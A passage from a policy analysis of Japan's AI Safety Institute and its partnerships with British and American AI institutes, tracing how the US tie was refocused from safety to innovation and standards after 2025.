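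There is little sign yet of what the partnership has produced. The Seoul meeting and the guide came a month later, but they did not result from it. Britain's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, had already announced in April that the guidance would appear in July, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). In October the two countries' joint committee on science and technology met in Tokyo, with ministers present for the first time. 春夏冬 (2026), in *日英科学技術協力合同委が東京で13回目 初めて閣僚級が出席、量子・AIなど15分野の協力を列挙*, reports that AI was one of 15 fields of cooperation. The committee operates under a 1994 agreement, so its meeting may not have been a session of the new dialogue, and no announcement of a first session has been found. In November Britain's next ambassador to Japan was still calling for closer cooperation on AI, according to *Next British Envoy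 to Japan Calls for Stronger Cooperation on AI* (2026).

### What Britain agreed with Australia and Canada

Britain has gone further with two other members of the Network. It signed a memorandum with Australia on 25 May 2026, three weeks before the partnership with Japan. According to the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026), the two sides aim to share information on new AI capabilities and risks, and on how best to test for them. The memorandum also provides for staff exchanges, according to ITPro's *UK and Australia agree to work more closely on AI security*. Australia was still setting up its institute at the time, so J-AISI's youth and small size alone cannot explain why it has no such memorandum.

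In October Britain renewed its partnership with Canada. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) covers shared information on frontier risks, technical standards and resilience to AI's effects on society. The two countries also commit only to "explore" staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. Neither agreement proves that any staff have been exchanged, but both mention exchanges, which the June text on AI with Japan does not.

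No published memorandum between J-AISI and UK AISI has been found, though an unpublished one may exist. ITPro's article could give the impression that there is one, because it credits UK AISI with "similar agreements" with research bodies in the world's major economies. The article seems to draw on an announcement by UK AISI's parent department, DSIT (2026), which wrote only that the institute shares best practice with such bodies through the Network and through bilateral partnerships. Japan could therefore be included because it is in the Network, even if it has no bilateral partnership with UK AISI.

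J-AISI does sign memoranda and work with individual partners. On 29 May 2026 it signed a memorandum with OpenAI, its second with an American developer, to explore cooperation on safety evaluation, benchmarks and cybersecurity, according to the Japan AI Safety Institute's *米OpenAI社とMOCを締結しました。* (2026). In October it held a joint technical workshop with the South Korean institute, which had worked with it in both of the Network's larger tests. A similar workshop would be a modest way for J-AISI and UK AISI to act on the June commitment.

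## What became of the American tie after 2025?

The partnership between J-AISI and its American counterpart formally continues, but in October 2025 the two governments agreed to shift its focus from AI safety towards innovation and industry standards. There is no known joint paper, test or workshop by the two institutes alone since then. J-AISI has meanwhile signed memoranda with two American AI developers, Anthropic and OpenAI.

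### A new purpose for the American institute

President Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. The order had required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. Three weeks later Vice-President JD Vance told the AI summit in Paris that the future of AI would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety".

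In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned US AISI into CAISI. *AI Safety Institute Landscape*, an unsigned online overview, quotes his complaint that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". His department wanted the centre to be the AI industry's main contact in government for testing and joint research. The centre would also write voluntary standards, assess demonstrable risks such as help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, and guard against foreign rules that burdened American companies. It had little to object to in Japan, where AI guidelines are voluntary and the 2025 AI law mainly promotes research and use.

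CAISI continued to test models. On 5 May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to examine their models before and after release, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). The companies may supply versions with weakened safeguards or none, which lets testers see what a model can do that its safeguards would normally block. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that CAISI had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit the Commerce Secretary's directives.

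This work has since become harder for outsiders to follow. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In November the Associated Press reported that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research (carried by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, 2026). Its staff had also been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

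By then the centre had another new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026) describes Trump's campaign to replace the term "AI" with "super intelligence", which the new name matches. The October 2025 agreement with Japan uses the older name, CAISI.

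### The Technology Prosperity Deal

Kimi Onoda, Japan's minister for science and technology policy, and Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, signed the Technology Prosperity Deal in Tokyo on 28 October 2025. *Memorandum of Cooperation, Regarding the Technology Prosperity Deal* (Cabinet Office of Japan, 2025) covers AI, telecoms, medicines, quantum technology, fusion and space. The Cabinet Office, Japan's party to the deal, also runs the council above J-AISI, but Kratsios's office had no comparable formal role above CAISI, a Commerce Department body.

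The partnership between the institutes is the seventh of eight points on AI. Other points cover exports of Japanese and American AI, from hardware to applications, and tighter protection of sensitive technology. The seventh begins with "advancing and refocusing the partnership". The institutes' shared mission is now to promote AI innovation by fostering a secure and trustworthy "ecosystem". They are to work towards best practice in metrology and towards industry standards, and to improve understanding of advanced models and of AI in particular sectors, all to "drive continued AI adoption".

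Metrology is the science of measurement. In AI, it includes working out what a test really measures, how uncertain the result is, and whether another laboratory would get the same one.

| | April 2024 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Collaboration on AI safety | AI innovation and adoption, in a secure and trustworthy ecosystem |
| Standards | Interoperable standards for AI safety | Industry standards |
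| Testing | Methods and evaluations for AI safety | Best practice in measurement, and better understanding of advanced models |
| Particular sectors | Not mentioned | Better understanding of how each uses AI |
| National guidance | A crosswalk between the AI GfB and the AI RMF | A separate point on guidelines, which names neither institute |
| Support for each other's institute | Promised | Not mentioned |

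Cooperation on standards survived best, while testing survived in a weaker form. The memorandum does not use the word "evaluation", but the institutes can hardly measure or understand advanced models without testing them. The word "safety" appears only once, in J-AISI's name.

The new purpose could change which tests come first. Comparing the institutes' ways of measuring how often a medical chatbot gives wrong advice, for example, would fit the deal well, because hospitals are more likely to adopt a product whose error rate they trust. A joint test of whether a model helps people build weapons would also fit, since the deal covers advanced models and security, but would do less for adoption. The 2024 wording covered both kinds of test without favouring the commercial one.

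The point on guidelines calls for the two countries to understand each other's frameworks and harmonise practices where applicable. This continues the aim of the crosswalk, the institutes' main joint product, but the governments did not say who should do this work.

The deal isn't binding and commits neither side to spending money. Either government can leave by giving written notice, which takes effect after 180 days if the two cannot agree on a date. McKenzie (2025), in *US Signs Tech Deals with Japan and South Korea*, quotes Cole Donovan, a former White House and State Department official, who said it could be years before such cooperation had tangible results. Donovan also thought the deal signalled an intention to extend the two countries' formal agreement on science and technology, which they did in October 2026.

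South Korea signed a similar deal in the same week. The White House's *The United States Signs Technology Prosperity Deals with Japan and Korea* uses the same words for both Asian institutes, describing the change as refocusing their partnerships with CAISI "on metrology and standards innovation". This summary omits the word "advancing" and the understanding of advanced models. The identical wording suggests that the refocusing was American policy towards partner institutes in general rather than a response to anything J-AISI had done.

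In *Trump Embraces Japan and Korea AI Tech Stacks and Investment Commitments*, a consultancy's client note, Heidlage and Ngiow also found the two deals nearly identical. They considered joint promotion of AI exports the administration's core objective. Kratsios presented the Japanese deal as an alternative to international rules. According to McKenzie, he said in Japan that week, "We reject global governance of AI innovation". The United States nevertheless stayed in the International Network.

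### A year of follow-up, with little about the institutes

J-AISI does not mention the deal in its report for 2025, which it published five months after the signing. It lists the United States only among the partners with which it exchanged views, alongside Malta and Malaysia. It commissioned or conducted one study of American practice, a survey of how companies there, mainly in finance, combine AI governance with cybersecurity. Its partner was an American research firm, not CAISI.

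Later material is no more informative. In English slides from July 2026, the Japan AI Safety Institute (2026) presents its international work entirely through the Network, and mentions the United States there as the country that took the initiative in launching it. *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合* (春夏冬, 2026) reproduces the list of international activities since November 2024 from J-AISI's website. Its eight entries include the Network's joint tests, two conferences that J-AISI helped to organise and the memoranda with the two companies. None is a bilateral activity with the American institute. The only one with a single foreign institute is the two-day workshop with South Korea in October 2026, where about thirty people compared methods.

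The governments did follow up on other parts of their technology agenda. In March 2026 Trump received Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi in Washington. The White House fact sheet on their meeting, *President Donald J. Trump Strengthens U.S.-Japan Alliance*, cites the Technology Prosperity Deal only in connection with biotechnology and pharmaceutical supply chains. It also announces new cooperation on AI for scientific discovery between the US Department of Energy and Japan's science ministry, but it mentions neither institute.

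That scientific cooperation grew quickly. In June the Department of Energy and two Japanese ministries announced a $1 billion partnership under the Genesis Mission, Trump's programme for using AI in science, according to the department's *United States and Japan Announce Historic $1 Billion Partnership*. By October it had eleven joint teams. Distance, language and the change of president therefore cannot explain why the two AI institutes have produced so little together. Money and political attention probably explain much of the difference, since the Department of Energy has large national laboratories and the institutes' clause came without a budget.

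At the annual US-Japan Cyber Dialogue at the end of June, the two governments agreed to exchange assessments of cyber threats, including the growing part that AI plays in them. The reported commitments give no task to CAISI or J-AISI. IANS's *US and Japan Boost Cyber Cooperation with AI, Crypto Focus* (2026) lists NIST in the American delegation and METI in the Japanese one, so organisations close to both institutes took part. It does not mention the institutes themselves, though their staff may have attended or advised.

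On 4 October 2026, Kratsios met Onoda's successor, Toshiharu Furukawa, in Kyoto to review the deal's first year. According to IANS's *US, Japan deepen technology partnership* (2026), the governments promised more dialogue on "super intelligence" and said they would work towards best practices for industry standards. They had promised nearly the same a year earlier. On medicines, by contrast, they reported an information-sharing platform for regulators and a first list of ingredients whose supply chains they would study.

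The October review also included plans for "physical SI", which would combine Japanese robotics with American models. The governments want exchanges, joint research and joint challenges. J-AISI already has a working group on robot safety and could contribute, but IANS reports no role for J-AISI or CAISI.

In November, Japan, the United States, Britain and seven other countries signed the San Francisco Declaration on protecting the technologies and infrastructure behind AI supply chains. Jiji Press' *Japan, U.S., Britain, Others to Boost AI Supply Chain Security* (2026) presents it as a measure aimed at China and does not mention the institutes. Supply-chain security is outside J-AISI's usual work, so this omission means less than the one in the Kyoto review.

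### Memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI

J-AISI signed its memorandum with Anthropic on 29 October 2025, one day after the governments signed theirs. The summary published in the Japan AI Safety Institute's *米Anthropic社とMOCを締結しました。* (2025) uses language closer to that of safety institutes than the governments' deal does. The memorandum's stated aim is to advance the science of AI evaluation. The two parties plan to exchange information on how companies can assess the capabilities, limits and risks of models, and any tools and benchmarks they share should work internationally.

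The OpenAI memorandum of May 2026 adds cybersecurity but is a weaker commitment, since the two sides will only "explore opportunities for cooperation", according to the Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI). They will exchange views on safety in particular industries and share knowledge of evaluation methods. The emphasis on industries suits J-AISI, which has been working on evaluation in healthcare and robotics.

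Neither summary mentions access to unreleased models, joint tests, confidential test results or permission to work around a model's safeguards. J-AISI has published only summaries of the memoranda, so the full texts could contain more, but a J-AISI report suggests that the Anthropic memorandum does not. Five months after signing it, J-AISI wrote that the British and American institutes were evaluating models with companies and that Japan "also needs to explore cooperation" of this kind. J-AISI is unlikely to have written this if Anthropic had already agreed to provide models for testing before release.

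CAISI had obtained such access from three other companies less than four weeks before J-AISI signed with OpenAI. The American institute has advantages because the developers are in its own country and their government is an important customer and potential regulator. J-AISI has less to offer a company, apart from knowledge of Japanese language and business and a route into the Japanese market.

Early access matters more to the Japanese government than it did in 2024. The June 2026 draft of the revised AI Basic Plan highlights cyberattacks that exploit AI, and Jiji Press reported that officials were thinking of advanced models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Jiji also reported planned cooperation with foreign agencies, but did not say which agencies or whether the cooperation would include testing. The government planned to seek cabinet approval after a public consultation, and it is unclear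 whether the final version kept these passages.

J-AISI has also begun to examine such risks itself. 春夏冬's article on the Korean workshop mentions a J-AISI evaluation of how well models develop attack code. GLM-5.2, which anyone can download, averaged 2.80 points out of 16, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 5.22. The evaluation gives J-AISI some experience to bring to a joint exercise with CAISI, whose agreements with developers also concern national security.

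### Did the partnership survive?

The tie arguably survived the change of administration because J-AISI was already doing the kind of work the Americans now wanted. In its 2025 report, J-AISI described its purpose as addressing risks and driving innovation in the use of AI. It had set up its working group on healthcare, robotics, data quality and conformity assessment (checking whether a product meets a standard) in March 2025, seven months before the deal, which mentioned sector-specific applications. Its staff help run Japan's side of the international standards committee on AI and chaired the drafting of two Japanese standards. J-AISI and METI are jointly responsible for the study group that updates the AI GfB. J-AISI did not have to drop a programme or change its name to fit the deal.

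This explains why the deal was easy for Japan to sign, but not why so little followed. J-AISI's account of its standards work in 2025 lists contacts in Canada, Britain, Luxembourg, Switzerland, Germany and France, as well as Microsoft, but no American government body. Japanese and American experts may well meet in the international committee, but a partnership refocused on standards should appear in this part of the report if anywhere. The best excuse is timing, since the report came only five months after the deal, which was signed during a US government shutdown.

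The two institutes' priorities also match less closely than the deal's wording suggests. J-AISI is building a set of Japanese safety benchmarks called JAI-Trust, with eight subgroups. Those on jailbreaking, information leaks, agents and security would suit CAISI. Others cover bias and false information. The White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation and diversity from the AI RMF, so it is unlikely to want CAISI to work on those subjects.

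A more sceptical view is that the partnership survived in name but the shared work on safety did not. The text supports this, because the governments replaced safety with innovation as the aim and dropped the word "evaluation", and so does the lack of any joint product since. But the two institutes had shared little safety work before then. They had compared guidance and checked a translation, and their joint testing took place in the Network with other countries. Their last known bilateral publication, the second part of the crosswalk, came out in September 2024, four months before Trump took office. The joint work on evaluations that the new administration abandoned had been promised but had not started.

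McKenzie, like Heidlage and Ngiow, discusses the deal as a whole and takes neither position on the institutes. The evidence favours the sceptical view of what has happened since October 2025, but not the idea that much was lost. The institutes may still be cooperating privately, and CAISI's silence proves little now that it has stopped publishing research. J-AISI's silence is stronger evidence, because it publicises meetings, memoranda and training courses with much smaller partners and would have had good reason to announce a project with the Americans.
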